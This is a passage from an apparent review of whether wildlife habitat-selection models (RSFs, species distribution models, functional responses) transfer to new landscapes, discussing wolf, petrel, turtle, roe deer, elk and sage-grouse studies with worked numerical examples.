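Mech (2006), in *Prediction Failure of a Wolf Landscape Model*, used a larger sample, 101 pack territories formed between 1993 and 2004, and came to the opposite conclusion. Sixty of them lay mainly in land that the model had rated below 50%, and 22 lay in land rated below 10%. More than a third of the land rated above 50% had no known packs, although it was within reach of dispersing wolves. Mech used a crude method, enlarging the published suitability map, laying a transparent copy of the territory map over it and reading the values by eye. Restricting the comparison to the 54 territories mapped by radio tracking gave similar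 results.

Mladenoff, Clayton and colleagues (2006) argued in *L. D. Mech Critique of Our Work Lacks Scientific Validity* that the model was still predicting wolf recolonisation successfully after more than 25 years. They also objected that Mech had ignored how much land fell into each suitability class. Mech (2006) replied in *Mladenoff et al. Rebut Lacks Supportive Data* that this objection undercuts the model, because the classes predict nothing if wolves settle in each one in proportion to its area.

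Mech is right about that hypothetical case, but the counts don't show that it applies. Mech counted 22 packs in land rated below 10% and 9 in land rated 95% or higher. Suppose the first class made up 70% of the region and the second made up 3%. Packs would then be almost ten times as dense in the best-rated land as in the worst, and the model would have ranked the land well. If the two classes covered equal areas, the ranking would be backwards. Mech's table lists packs without areas, so readers can't use it to check the ranking. It does show that a planner who treated 50% as the boundary of future wolf range would have missed most of the new packs. That is a serious failure for a map that Wisconsin used in its wolf management plan, even if the ranking was sound.

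Mech argued that the model went wrong because wolves don't need wilderness. In parts of Europe they visit villages at night and den in wheat fields. The first Wisconsin packs lived far from roads partly because people killed the wolves that lived elsewhere, and partly because the colonisers came from wild parts of Minnesota and spread outwards from there. On this account, the road coefficient reflected where wolves had survived as much as where they chose to live. If people killed fewer wolves near roads, the coefficient would change even if the wolves' preferences didn't. Sickley and Wydeven themselves accepted in 2008 that selection may change once the best habitat is full, and calculated a new model. By then the state's wolf population had grown from fewer than 50 to more than 500.

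Gantchoff, Beyer and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution model transferability for a wide-ranging species, the Gray Wolf*, used more recent data to test how well a model from Minnesota, Wisconsin or Michigan predicted wolf locations in the other two states. The 3,513 locations came from winter surveys, mostly of tracks and other sign, and not from collars, so they show where wolves had been but not how any one wolf moved. Gantchoff and colleagues related 478 locations from each state to land cover, roads, water and snowfall, and averaged the predictions of eight types of model.

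The models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 within their own states and 0.78 to 0.80 in the other states, a clear loss but still far better than chance. A model's AUC in its own state did not predict how well it did in the others, although three models are too few to say much about that. Gantchoff and colleagues also tried drawing the available points from all three states instead of from the training state alone. This raised the average AUC in the training state from 0.92 to 0.95 but lowered the AUCs in the other two, probably because wolf habitat there then counted as available but unused, since the wolves living there weren't in the training data. The choice of available points can therefore raise a model's AUC where it was trained while making its predictions worse elsewhere.

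The model fitted in Minnesota performed best, correctly identifying 88% of the wolf locations in Michigan and Wisconsin. Minnesota is also the only one of the three states with the full range of distances from cropland, one of the two most important variables. The models fitted in Michigan and Wisconsin performed poorly in Minnesota, where some of those distances were absent from the data used to fit them.

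All the models also rated parts of Michigan's Lower Peninsula as suitable, but no breeding population lives there. The Straits of Mackinac separate it from the wolves to the north, which can cross only in winters with enough ice. The map scores land by its habitat, whether or not wolves can reach it, much as an RSF scores a meadow beyond a gorge. The Lower Peninsula also has more farms, roads and people, which may help keep wolves out.

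Earlier studies had put the chance of finding wolves very low where there was more than 0.7 km of road per square kilometre, but half of the wolf locations in this survey were above that density. Gantchoff and colleagues caution that their survey methods could explain part of this difference, and much of the tracking took place along roads.

### Petrels, turtles and the Southern Ocean

The clearest failure involves grey petrels, seabirds that breed on remote islands in the Southern Hemisphere and spend the months between breeding seasons far out at sea. In *Poor Transferability of Species Distribution Models for a Pelagic Predator*, Torres, Sutton and colleagues (2015) tracked 18 birds that travelled from Antipodes Island to the central South Pacific and nine that travelled from the Kerguelen Islands to the south-eastern Indian Ocean. Light-sensing leg tags gave two positions a day, with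 an average error of about 186 km, so the data showed only broad patterns.

The name "species distribution model" covers many methods for relating where a species occurs to the conditions there. With tracking data and available points, such a model does much the same job as an RSF. Torres and colleagues used boosted regression trees, a machine learning method that combines thousands of small decision trees and can fit curves and interactions that a simple RSF would miss. They built one model for each population and a combined model for both. Each had to distinguish the core areas where the birds spent most of their time from the wider range around them. The AUC was 0.96 for the Antipodes model and 0.91 for the Kerguelen model, while a common convention treats anything above 0.7 as useful. The rank correlations were just as good until the models left home:

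| Model | Tested on its own population | Tested on the other population | Tested on Marion Island birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodes | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| Kerguelen | 0.96 | −0.57 | −0.36 |
| Combined | 0.97 and 0.96 | (trained on both) | −0.66 |

The home scores are somewhat inflated because Torres and colleagues held back a random 20% of the locations for testing, so the same birds supplied both training and test data. The Marion Island scores are based on only four birds. Still, none of the transfers gave a useful prediction, and the combined model, which should have been the most general, did worst.

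This is surprising because the two populations seemed to prefer similar conditions. Their models shared six variables, and both groups used water of 7 to 13°C with moderate currents. But the details differed with what was available in each ocean. Kerguelen birds used the areas where the well-mixed surface layer was deepest, while Antipodes birds used a band where it was shallower, between two deep areas. Antipodes birds were also more common over shallower parts of the seabed, around an undersea ridge, while Kerguelen birds showed no clear response to seabed depth and Marion birds were over very deep water. Seabed depth matters to petrels mainly because the shape of the seabed steers currents, which affect where prey gathers.

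Torres and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains the failure, because if it did, a model trained on two oceans should have done better than a model trained on one. But the combined model could still have overfitted, since it had 3,250 trees and two regions may be too few for it to learn which patterns are general. Whatever the cause, the error would have had practical consequences. Longline fishing kills petrels by accident, and the models placed the Marion Island birds in waters with little of it, but the tracks showed them in heavily fished waters.

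Models of green turtles transferred much better, over an even greater distance. *A comparative framework to develop transferable species distribution models* (Cullen, Domit and colleagues, 2024) fitted RSFs to 49 turtles from the Gulf of Mexico and tested them in Brazil and Qatar. The models used only three variables: depth, sea surface temperature and the growth rate of plankton and other plants at the base of the food web. The ten-class rank correlation, calculated monthly, was high in Qatar and along the Brazilian mainland.

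However, the scores were poor when Cullen and colleagues included turtles around a small Brazilian archipelago, which supplied about 41% of the Brazilian locations. They attribute this to the maps' 5 km grid, which is coarse for small islands, and excluded the full Brazilian data set when choosing among models. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the good scores apply only to locations where the grid was suitable. They also used the mainland and Qatar data to choose the model type and map resolution, so the chosen model's scores are probably a little higher than they would be on new data.

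In their comparisons, adding what biologists know about the turtles' preferred temperature didn't help, and neither did fitting separate responses for juveniles and adults. A fairly simple regression did almost as well as the best method, which was more flexible.

In June 2026, Wilson, Trathan and colleagues published *Temporal and spatial transferability in telemetry-based dynamic species distribution models*, which used tracks of seals, penguins, albatrosses, whales and other Southern Ocean predators. They combined eight types of model with three ways of drawing available points, giving 24 configurations. They tested each configuration on 85 predictions for the same population in a different year and 42 for a different population of the same species, and scored the results with the continuous Boyce index.

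Prediction across years worked. The best configuration averaged 0.79, and all eight model types averaged above 0.57 when the available points came from the whole area the animals covered. Most tests involved a year next to one in the training data, but a preliminary check on four long data sets found consistently high scores with gaps of up to five years. The training and test animals were different individuals, so the models had captured something that members of a population share.

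Predictions across populations mostly failed. Even the best configuration had an average score of only 0.36. In every configuration, at least 21% of tests scored below zero, which means the animals tended to be where the model predicted they wouldn't be, and more than 40% scored below 0.5, the threshold for a moderate score. These results come close to a success rate for transfers in tracked animals, but they cover only seven species in one ocean. Wilson and colleagues recommend avoiding transfers across space when the tracking data don't cover every population in the target area.

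### What separates the successes from the failures

Distance is a likely reason that models transfer poorly. Rousseau and Betts (2022), in *Factors influencing transferability in species distribution models*, tested models for 129 species of North American birds in different parts of each species' range. Very few species had models that transferred well, and accuracy fell with distance. The data were counts from breeding bird surveys, which don't measure movement directly, but they cover far more species than any of the tracking studies above. Torres and colleagues also mention earlier models that transferred well between sites up to 53 km apart, whereas their own were transferred across nearly 10,000 km. Sells and colleagues expect their bear models to become less accurate further from Montana.

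Yet the turtle models worked more than 10,000 km from the Gulf of Mexico, so distance alone can't determine how well a model transfers. It may matter mainly because distant places tend to differ more. Cullen and colleagues found that conditions in Brazil and Qatar were mostly very similar to those in the training data. Green turtles also eat almost only seagrass and algae in shallow water, and such a specialist may have few ways to respond differently in a new place. Rousseau and Betts likewise found that accuracy fell as conditions moved outside the range of the training data. In the Southern Ocean, though, a measure of the new conditions' unfamiliarity explained little of the variation in scores between populations, and more training data didn't reliably help either. The populations must have differed in something that the models' 11 environmental variables didn't capture, such as prey,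 predators or competitors.

In several of the failures, the mapped variable was a proxy for something else. Greenness stood in for bear food, roads for the danger of being shot, and seabed depth for currents and prey. In each case, the relationship between the proxy and what it represented seems to have differed between the training and test data. This explanation is likely but not demonstrated, because none of these studies measured the food or danger directly and showed that doing so would have made the models transfer. Torres and colleagues think that a functional response also contributed to the petrel result.

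Some of the difference in scores comes from the tests. Suppose a turtle model scores shallow water higher than deep water and makes no other distinction, and all the turtles are in the shallows. If 90% of the test map is deep water, the model has an AUC of 0.95. If the test map covers only the shallows, the same model has an AUC of 0.5. The turtle maps in Brazil included deep ocean, which probably made high scores easier to get, while the petrel models were tested on picking out core areas within a range that the birds already used. The Great Lakes wolf study covered both northern forest and southern farmland, so part of its AUC probably reflects how easy it is to tell the two apart. Scores from different studies therefore can't be ranked against each other.

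Cullen and colleagues' results also show that beating random is a lenient test. Their coarsest model, with a 40 km grid, scored better than random on average in both test regions, but they judged its maps uninformative about where to find turtles. Studies of fence removal can use an even more lenient test. *Predicting the impact of targeted fence removal on connectivity* checks a habitat model from before the fences by testing whether places that wildebeest in the Mara used in 2017–2021 score significantly higher than random points nearby. With enough GPS locations, a very small difference can pass that test.

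Selective publication could also have biased the evidence, but these studies don't show by how much or in which direction. Researchers may not publish the result when their model fails in a new landscape, though a striking failure may be easier to publish than a modest success. Whether a model gets tested also seems to depend on individual effort. Mech spent several years asking the wolf modellers to rerun their analysis with the new packs before publishing a rougher version, and Torres and colleagues describe transfer tests as rare. The study by Wilson and colleagues is less exposed to this bias than the others because they ran every configuration on a fixed set of populations and reported the poor results along with the good. It is also the tracking study with the most transfer tests, and its results for moving models between populations are among the least favourable.

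## Why does selection change when availability changes?

When ecologists move a fitted model to a new landscape, they usually update the availability of each habitat and keep the coefficients. Mysterud and Ims gave a reason to doubt this approach in *Functional responses in habitat use* (1998). They showed that animals don't always use a land cover type in proportion to its share of their home range. The term "functional response" comes from Holling, who in 1959 described how the number of prey a predator eats changes with the number available. Dupke, Peters and colleagues apply Holling's three curves to habitat in *Holling meets habitat selection* (2021). In a type I response, use rises in a straight line with availability. In type II, it rises quickly and then levels off. In type III, it follows an S shape, staying low until the habitat is fairly common and then climbing.

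A habitat coefficient can change with availability because the animal's preferences change, but it can also change because of the way ecologists calculate it, because the animal has to balance several needs, or because other animals have taken the best places. In those last three cases, the animal's goals could be the same everywhere, and a reward inferred in one environment could in principle transfer to another even though the coefficient doesn't. If elk instead wanted different things in different valleys, a reward inferred in one valley would have no obvious advantage over a copied policy in the next.

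### An elk that always spends 72% of its time in meadow

Beyer, Haydon and colleagues (2010), in *The interpretation of habitat preference metrics under use–availability designs*, showed how a coefficient can change while behaviour stays the same. Suppose meadow makes up a share r of a landscape and forest makes up the rest. An analyst has n1 used points in meadow and n0 in forest, and draws N available points, so that about rN of them fall in meadow and (1 − r)N in forest. The ratio of used to available points is then n1/(rN) in meadow and n0/((1 − r)N) in forest. If habitat is the only variable, the coefficient for meadow is the logarithm of the meadow ratio divided by the forest ratio. N cancels, which leaves

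b = ln[((1 − r)/r) × (n1/n0)]

The selection coefficient depends on n1/n0, which the animal determines, and on (1 − r)/r, which the landscape determines. If r changes while an elk keeps n1/n0 constant, the elk's coefficient has to change.

Suppose an elk has 36 fixes in meadow and 14 in forest, and spends 72% of its time in meadow regardless of how much meadow is available. If meadow covers half the land, b is ln(36/14), or 0.94, and an ecologist would report that the elk selects meadow. If meadow covers 72%, b is zero and the elk seems indifferent. If it covers 80%, b is −0.44 and the elk seems to avoid meadow. The table compares this elk with another that gives meadow a constant weight of 2.57, as an RSF assumes.

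| Meadow's share of the land | Constant time: use of meadow | Constant time: coefficient | Constant weight: use of meadow | Constant weight: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 2.33 | 39% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.94 | 72% | 0.94 |
| 80% | 72% | −0.44 | 91% | 0.94 |

The two elk behave identically where meadow covers half the land, so tracking data from there can't distinguish them. A model fitted to those data would predict 91% meadow use where meadow covers 80%. That prediction is correct for the elk with a constant weight but 19 percentage points too high for the other.

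The difference lies in how each elk chooses. Van Moorter, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring behavioural mechanisms in habitat selection studies*, distinguish hierarchical from simultaneous choice. An elk that chooses hierarchically in effect picks a habitat type and then a place within it, so its use of meadow depends only on its preference. An elk that chooses simultaneously compares all the places at once, so its use also depends on how many of them are meadow. In the paper's simulations, the animals' preferences never changed, but the results still showed strong functional responses when the method of analysis didn't match how the animals chose.

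IRL has the same weakness, because the soft choice rule's predictions depend as much on the list of actions as on the reward. If the actions are "go to meadow" and "go to forest", a difference of 0.94 in their values gives 72% meadow use in every landscape. If every hectare counts as a separate action, the same difference gives 91% where meadow covers 80% of the land, because there are more meadow actions. An IRL study with the wrong list would therefore repeat the RSF's error, even if its reward were correct.

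Beyer and colleagues conclude that estimates of preference from such data don't reveal an animal's intrinsic motivation. That is true of a coefficient taken alone, but too strong if the ecologist also knows how the animal chooses, since the coefficient of the elk with a constant weight means the same thing in every row of the table. Fixes from a single landscape can't provide that knowledge.

### Balancing food against safety

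Mysterud and Ims linked the functional response to trade-offs. Open ground often has good food but little shelter, so an animal that has eaten enough may return to the forest no matter how much meadow is available. *Functional responses in polar bear habitat selection* (2003) describes a similar trade-off for polar bears, between areas with plenty of prey and safer areas with little prey.

Suppose an elk grazes in meadow each day until it has eaten 12 kg of grass, then spends the rest of its time hiding in forest. In a valley where it can eat 1 kg an hour, it spends 12 hours a day in meadow. In another valley the grass is twice as thick, so it needs only six hours. If both valleys are half meadow and half forest, the meadow coefficient is ln(12/12), or 0, in the poorer valley and ln(6/18), or −1.10, in the richer one. The elk has the same goal in both valleys, but someone who read the coefficients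 as rewards would conclude that it likes meadow less when the meadow has more grass.

A single value for meadow can't express that goal, because an hour of grazing is worth a lot to a hungry elk and almost nothing to a full one. IRL would have the same problem if its states contained only locations. A reward could transfer between these valleys if the model also tracked hunger, which a GPS collar doesn't record.

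Trade-offs can lead animals to select a resource either more or less strongly as it becomes more available. *Same habitat types but different use* (Gaudry, Gaillard and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work in which red deer selected pasture more strongly when their home ranges contained less of it, as expected if they needed a certain amount of grazing and otherwise preferred forest. Reindeer did the opposite, selecting high-quality forage more strongly where it was more available. *Functional response in habitat selection and the tradeoffs between foraging niche components* compares reindeer in Brøggerhalvøya and the richer Sarsøyra. At Sarsøyra they used patches with less plant biomass, probably because there was enough food for them to choose quality over quantity.

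Dupke and colleagues looked for Holling's curves in 15,267 locations of 36 roe deer in the Bavarian Forest National Park. The deer's use of almost all 11 land cover types rose non-linearly with availability, most often along a type II curve. The shape varied with the season and the time of day, and in some cases between the sexes. The variation with time of day is good evidence for trade-offs, because a home range contains the same habitats at noon and at midnight, while the deer's needs and the risk of meeting people change. Earlier research on moose also suggests trade-offs, since their functional responses were most pronounced when predation risk was high or when mothers needed extra energy to produce milk.

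However, a type II curve doesn't by itself show that the animal's weights changed. The elk with a constant weight of 2.57 also produces one:

use of meadow = 2.57r ÷ (1 + 1.57r)

This has exactly the form of Holling's type II equation. Use rises steeply at first and then flattens because it can't exceed 100%. Dupke and colleagues hope that their curves will give each land cover type an attraction value that doesn't depend on availability. This would be useful for mapping, but each type would need several values because attraction varies by season and time of day.

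### How other animals change the coefficient

An elk might avoid a meadow it likes because the meadow is crowded. Avgar, Betini and Fryxell (2020), in *Habitat selection patterns are density dependent under the ideal free distribution*, worked out how crowding affects selection coefficients. The ideal free distribution, a theory from 1969, assumes that animals know the quality of every habitat, compete equally well and can move wherever they like. They keep moving until none can do better elsewhere, so every occupied habitat gives the same gain in fitness. Northrup and colleagues call the theory the foundation of habitat selection theory, but say that researchers rarely connect it explicitly to the models they fit.

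The connection takes three steps. For two habitats that differ in only one respect, by one unit, an exponential RSF coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio of animal densities:

b = ln(density in meadow ÷ density in forest)

The next step is a formula for what each animal gains. Avgar and colleagues add a direct benefit from conditions such as temperature or shelter to a benefit from food, and they try two formulas for the food. In words, one of them is

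gain from food = s × a × food ÷ (1 + a × b × food + c × density)

Here s is the gain from each item eaten, a is how fast an animal searches, b (not the selection coefficient here) is how long it takes to handle an item, and c is how much the animals get in each other's way. In the other formula, crowding reduces the amount of food each animal can find. The last step is to set the gains in the two habitats equal and solve for the densities.

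As an illustration, set a, b and c to one, and suppose that meadow has two units of food per hectare and forest has one. The habitats cover equal areas and don't differ in any other way. The gains are then equal when (1 + density in meadow) is twice (1 + density in forest), which gives

| Average density | Density in meadow | Density in forest | Coefficient for meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.61 |
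| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 27 | 13 | 0.73 |

At an average density of 0.5 or less, every animal would be in the meadow. As numbers grow, more of them move into the forest and the coefficient falls by more than half, though the food and the benefit of eating it stay the same. The coefficient also depends on the total amount of food. If the meadow had 11 units of food and the forest had 10, the difference would still be one unit, but at an average density of 2 the coefficient would be only 0.14 instead of 1.10.

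Avgar and colleagues solved 12 such cases, combining each of the two food formulas with six ways two habitats can differ. The coefficient depended on the density of animals in nine cases, on the density of food in eight, and on neither in only two. The changes were never linear, and when the habitats differed in conditions such as shelter rather than food, the coefficient generally fell and then rose as density increased. Avgar and colleagues conclude that "there is no reason to expect exponential habitat selection models to be transferable" between places with different densities of animals or food.

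The conclusion is about whether coefficients stay constant, and a map can still be useful if they change somewhat. In the table, meadow remains the better-used habitat at every density, so a model fitted at one density would still rank the two habitats correctly at another. Avgar and colleagues also chose their parameter values arbitrarily, so the results show what kinds of change to expect but not how large they are in nature. The ranking is less reliable when habitats differ in several ways at once. If the places with the most food are also the most dangerous, a growing population may shift from safety towards food, because food runs short and each animal's risk of being caught usually falls. A model fitted when animals were scarce could then predict the wrong direction of selection.

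Real animals don't know every habitat or move freely, but some experiments support the general idea. Avgar and colleagues describe tanks in which water fleas gathered less strongly around food when the depth with the most food was also the coldest. In another experiment, flour beetles balanced warmth against food differently depending on how crowded they were. A field study, *Functional responses in habitat selection are density dependent in a large herbivore* (van Beest, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2015), reports that the functional response itself can change with population density.

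Wolves compete in a different way, because packs hold territories. *Territorial landscapes* uses radio-collar data from 1994 to 2013, when wolves were recolonising Michigan, and treats land that already has a pack as less attractive to newcomers. The habitat available to a new pack therefore shrinks as the population grows, even if the vegetation and roads stay the same. *Territoriality drives preemptive habitat selection in recovering wolves* covers a population that grew from about 50 animals to more than 600. Selection changed with density, and the pattern best matched a version of the theory in which the first arrivals take the best sites and keep them, so later packs have to accept worse ones. This may partly explain why many of the packs Mech counted in Wisconsin had settled on land with low ratings.

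If fitness gain is the reward, the animals in all these examples want the same things at every density. The other animals are part of the environment, so a reward based on food and safety could transfer to a new environment even though a preference value assigned to meadow would not. But using that reward to predict where a newcomer goes would require estimating how many animals are already in each habitat and what they will do.

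### Roe deer in three forests

Some differences in selection might still come from the animals themselves. Gaudry and colleagues tracked 61 female roe deer in three French forests (Chizé, La Petite Pierre and Trois-Fontaines) during spring and summer, when raising fawns takes the most energy. All three forests have the same three habitat types: shrubs, stands of young trees, and mature forest. A model that allowed habitat selection to differ between the forests fitted the data better than one that didn't.

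At Chizé and La Petite Pierre, the deer avoided shrubs that covered less than 20% of the home range and selected shrubs that covered more. At Trois-Fontaines, the richest forest, Gaudry and colleagues found no such functional response. They also compared deer whose home ranges contained the same mix of habitats. Where mature forest dominated and shrubs were rare, the model predicted that a deer at Trois-Fontaines would use the shrubs more than one at La Petite Pierre.

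A constant time budget, as in the elk example, can't explain the pattern at the two poorer sites. It would make the selection coefficient for shrubs fall as they became more common, but the deer's selection for shrubs rose. Gaudry and colleagues think that searching for scarce shrubs isn't worth the effort for a deer when the food there is poor. At Chizé, the deer also had to choose between plentiful food in the shrubs and better food in the mature forest.

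It is tempting to say that the deer in the three forests have different preferences, but the word "shrubs" doesn't mean the same thing in each. Gaudry and colleagues measured plant biomass in grams per square metre and used the occurrence of hornbeam as an indicator of food quality:

| Habitat | Chizé | La Petite Pierre | Trois-Fontaines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrubs | 127 g, hornbeam 4.5% | 95 g, hornbeam 0.5% | 172 g, hornbeam 24.3% |
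| Young trees | 114 g, hornbeam 10.8% | 96 g, hornbeam 0.3% | 85 g, hornbeam 45.5% |
| Mature forest | 61 g, hornbeam 12.3% | 39 g, hornbeam 0.4% | 136 g, hornbeam 36.6% |

The biomass figures are rough, with standard errors larger than the averages at La Petite Pierre and Trois-Fontaines, but the difference in hornbeam is much clearer. Hornbeam occurred about fifty times as often in shrubs at Trois-Fontaines as in shrubs at La Petite Pierre, so deer with the same tastes could reasonably treat shrubs differently in the two forests. The forests also differed in climate, hunting and competition with other species. The study is strong evidence against transferring a coefficient for "shrubs" between forests, but it doesn't show that the deer have different preferences.

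### What deer did when their feeding site closed

An experiment can change the food available to the same animals. In *Preference and familiarity mediate spatial responses of a large herbivore*, Ranc, Moorcroft and colleagues (2020) studied roe deer in the eastern Italian Alps, where people put out corn at feeding sites in winter. The researchers blocked access to the food at each deer's most-used site for two weeks, then reopened it. Other sites stayed open throughout, with as much corn as the deer could eat. The data cover 25 animal-years, so a deer tracked in two winters counts twice.

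| Share of use | Before closure | During closure | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual feeding site | 31% | 4% | 18% |
| Other feeding sites | 2% | 16% | 8% |
| Natural vegetation | 67% | 80% | 73% |

While the site was closed, the deer moved further per hour, and their average home range grew from 27 to 35 hectares. The deer that had used feeding sites most beforehand changed their behaviour most. This is partly a result of the design, because the closure took little food from deer that rarely ate corn, but the deer that had used feeding sites most also used the alternative sites more. Ranc and colleagues suggest that temperament is involved. Deer with lower body temperatures at capture, which they take as a sign of boldness, tended to use feeding sites more, though the correlation was weak (−0.37, p = 0.084).

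The deer's partial return to their usual site is the most interesting result for the claim about rewards. A copied policy would have kept sending them to the site while it was closed. A model that gave every open feeding site the same reward would have predicted their move to other sites, but it would have predicted the return only if the usual site was also closer or safer. Ranc and colleagues attribute the return to familiarity. If a deer likes a familiar place for its own sake, familiarity belongs in the reward. But the deer may simply know more about the place, such as how to get there and where to hide, and then familiarity belongs in a model of what the deer knows. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Use of the usual site had recovered to only 18% two weeks after it reopened, so the deer may also have learned something about the other sites during the closure.

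It is hard to show that familiarity affects where animals go without an experiment. In Van Moorter and colleagues' simulations, animals with no attachment to familiar places seemed to have one whenever the habitat model left out something that mattered to them. Animals return to good places, and if the model doesn't include what makes a place good, an analyst can mistake those returns for attachment. Van Moorter and colleagues note that all field studies have incomplete habitat models. Ranc and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling the food, although the sites could still have differed in their surroundings.

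Preferences could also differ because animals learn them. Nielsen, Shafer and colleagues (2013), in *Does learning or instinct shape habitat selection?*, point out that ecologists often fit habitat models without considering the mechanism behind selection. The mechanism matters for transfer because an inherited preference might be common to a whole species, while a learned one could differ between neighbouring valleys.

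### Has use changed, or only selection?

Ecologists disagree about how to detect a functional response. Some test whether use changes with availability, and others test whether selection does. The two tests can give different answers, as they do for the elk that always spends 72% of its time in meadow.

In *Functional responses in habitat selection*, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) compared the common methods on simulated data and on data from Canada lynx and woodland caribou. They found that the methods test different hypotheses, although researchers tend to treat them as interchangeable. The most widely used methods also have statistical problems. Researchers often estimate a coefficient for each animal and plot it against availability, but the estimates are unreliable for animals that have very little of the habitat. Suppose an elk has 50 location fixes and its home range is 1% meadow.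 One fix in meadow gives a coefficient of 0.70, three give 1.84, and zero gives no finite estimate. A couple of chance visits could therefore create a trend at the low-availability end of the plot. Holbrook and colleagues also found that giving each animal its own intercept can shift its coefficient as availability changes.

Stevens, Roberts and colleagues (2023) used two of these methods in *Effects of large‐scale disturbance on animal space use* to study greater sage-grouse, a ground-nesting bird that depends on sagebrush. In 2018 a fire burned more than 40,000 hectares of one of their two study areas in Idaho. Between 2015 and 2020 they tracked 269 nesting females and 67 females that raised broods. They tested for a response in use by regressing the average conditions at used points on the average conditions at available points, and for a response in selection by doing the same with logarithms.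 In both tests, a slope other than one counts as a functional response.

They ran both tests because a functional response in selection can be an artefact of changing availability when use has stayed the same. Beyer and colleagues made the same point, but the test of use doesn't fully solve the problem. For the elk that always spends 72% of its time in meadow, the slope of use on availability is zero. Because the slope isn't one, the test would indicate a functional response in use, even though the elk's use never changes. Based on the three landscapes in the earlier table, the elk with a constant weight would have a slope of about 0.87, so the test could flag that elk too. The test checks whether the slope is one, not whether behaviour or the coefficient has changed.

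It works better for variables such as the percentage of sagebrush cover at each point. If cover followed a bell curve with the same spread in every landscape, a constant coefficient would raise the average at used points above the landscape average by a constant amount, and the slope would be one. But a fire can easily change the spread. An owl study, *Weather Conditions Drive Dynamic Habitat Selection in a Generalist Predator*, tests the slope against both zero and one to distinguish constant use from proportional use. The owls used their two main land cover types more evenly than availability would predict, but weather explained more of the variation in use than availability did.

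The sage-grouse results were usually the same whichever test Stevens and colleagues used, except for bare ground. Bare ground increased by 84% in the burned study area. Its use around nests rose less than its availability on the ordinary scale, but in proportion to it on the logarithmic scale. The clearest response was to sagebrush. Average sagebrush cover at nests stayed above 25% even where the average available cover was below 15%, while the two were about equal where sagebrush was plentiful. After the fire, Stevens and colleagues found no nests inside the burned area. A simple explanation is that a nest needs a certain amount of cover, and females look harder for it when it is scarce. If so, the need stayed the same after the fire, although the measured strength of selection changed. However, this interpretation is based on only nine combinations of site and year.

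Whatever the cause, models fitted to data from before the fire predicted use poorly afterwards. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and observed use after the fire. Some of the models had coefficients that could vary with average availability, as in a GFR.

| Period | Coefficients vary with availability | Constant coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting | −0.36 | 0.19 |
| First three weeks with chicks | 0.62 | 0.01 |
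| Next three weeks | −0.03 | −0.54 |

Allowing the coefficients to vary improved the brood predictions but worsened the nest predictions. Before the fire, the birds had experienced a narrower range of conditions, so the models had little information about how selection would change outside that range. The scores are also imperfect because Stevens and colleagues kept the class boundaries they had set before the fire. The ten classes probably no longer covered equal areas, so a class could have had few birds simply because it contained little land.

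### Which causes the data can separate

A change in the coefficient between two landscapes is compatible with all four causes. Additional observations can narrow them down:

| Possible cause | Observation that would support it | What a reward would need in order to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | Use stays level as availability changes | The right list of options |
| A trade-off between needs | Use changes with the hour or season in the same home range | Hunger, risk and other needs |
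| Competition | Selection changes with the number of animals in an unchanged landscape | A forecast of where the others will be |
| Different preferences or knowledge | Animals behave differently under the same conditions | Separate rewards, or a model of what each animal knows |

Some of the explanations in the table can be true together. For example, an elk that needs a fixed number of hours of grazing faces a trade-off, and its selection coefficient also changes with the availability of meadow, even if its behaviour stays the same, because the coefficient compares use with availability. Location data alone can show that the elk's use of meadow is constant, but not why. Adding more grass to the same meadows would help distinguish the possible reasons. An elk that grazes until it is full should then spend less time there, while one that likes to spend 72% of its time in meadow should not.

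Data from the same place over time are more informative than comparisons between places. The roe deer in Bavaria had the same land cover at noon and midnight, and the recolonising wolves' landscape changed little while their numbers grew more than tenfold. In the three French forests, food, hunting, climate and competitors all differed at once, and the study had only those three forests to separate their effects.

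Real differences in preference are the hardest to establish, because an unmeasured difference in food, danger or crowding can always look like a difference in preference. Ranc and colleagues come closest to establishing them, because their deer differed in how much they used the same kind of feeding site before anyone closed it. But they say these differences could come from either the deer themselves or each deer's surroundings.

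## Can better-built habitat models predict new landscapes?

A selection coefficient estimated in one landscape does not show how selection will change in another. Ecologists have tried to address this by tracking animals in several landscapes and modelling how selection varies among them. They have also pooled data from different populations and distinguished the places an animal could reach from the ones it chose. These methods often improve the fit to existing data, but fewer have been tested on landscapes that were not used to build the model.

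### An animal whose rules never change

In *Generalized Functional Responses for Species Distributions*, Matthiopoulos, Hebblewhite and colleagues (2011) began with a simulated animal that needs both food and cover. Aldossari (2023) reuses the simulation in the thesis *Transferable species distribution modelling* and describes its rules. The animal gains energy by eating and loses some at every time step. When hungry, it moves towards places with more food. Once its energy passes an upper threshold, it moves towards better cover until its energy falls below a lower threshold, then looks for food again. Its eating rate levels off where food is plentiful.

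Matthiopoulos and colleagues fitted an ordinary habitat model in a landscape with equal overall amounts of food and cover, and the model reproduced the animal's use of space well. When they moved the animal to a landscape where the ratio of the two was 1:9, the old coefficients predicted its use of space poorly, although it was following the same rules. A plausible reason is that the time an animal needs to fill up depends on how much food it finds, so the balance between feeding and hiding shifts with the landscape.

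Matthiopoulos and colleagues use this case against a common assumption, that a habitat model will work elsewhere as long as it isn't tied to particular map coordinates. Their remedy is the generalized functional response (GFR), an RSF whose coefficients are themselves functions of availability. In its simplest form, the coefficient for food is

food coefficient = baseline + c1 × (average food in the landscape) + c2 × (average cover in the landscape)

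and the coefficient for cover has the same form with its own three numbers. To estimate c1 and c2, the analyst needs data from several landscapes with different averages. A single regression can then do the whole job, because multiplying the food at each point by the landscape's average food gives a variable whose coefficient is c1.

In principle, selection could depend on the availability of every possible combination of food and cover, but modelling this would require far too many parameters. Matthiopoulos and colleagues therefore summarise availability by the average of each habitat variable. A second-order version adds the averages of the squared values, which reflect how much a resource varies. With two habitat variables, the simple version has eight terms and the second-order version has 14. With seven variables, as in the grizzly bear models, even the simple version would have 63.

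The invented elk that always spends 72% of its time in meadow shows what a GFR can do. Its coefficients where meadow covers 20%, 50% and 80% of the land, given earlier, lie on a straight line:

meadow coefficient = 3.25 − 4.62 × (meadow's share of the land)

The table applies this line to three new landscapes, and compares it with an ordinary RSF that keeps the coefficient at 0.94.

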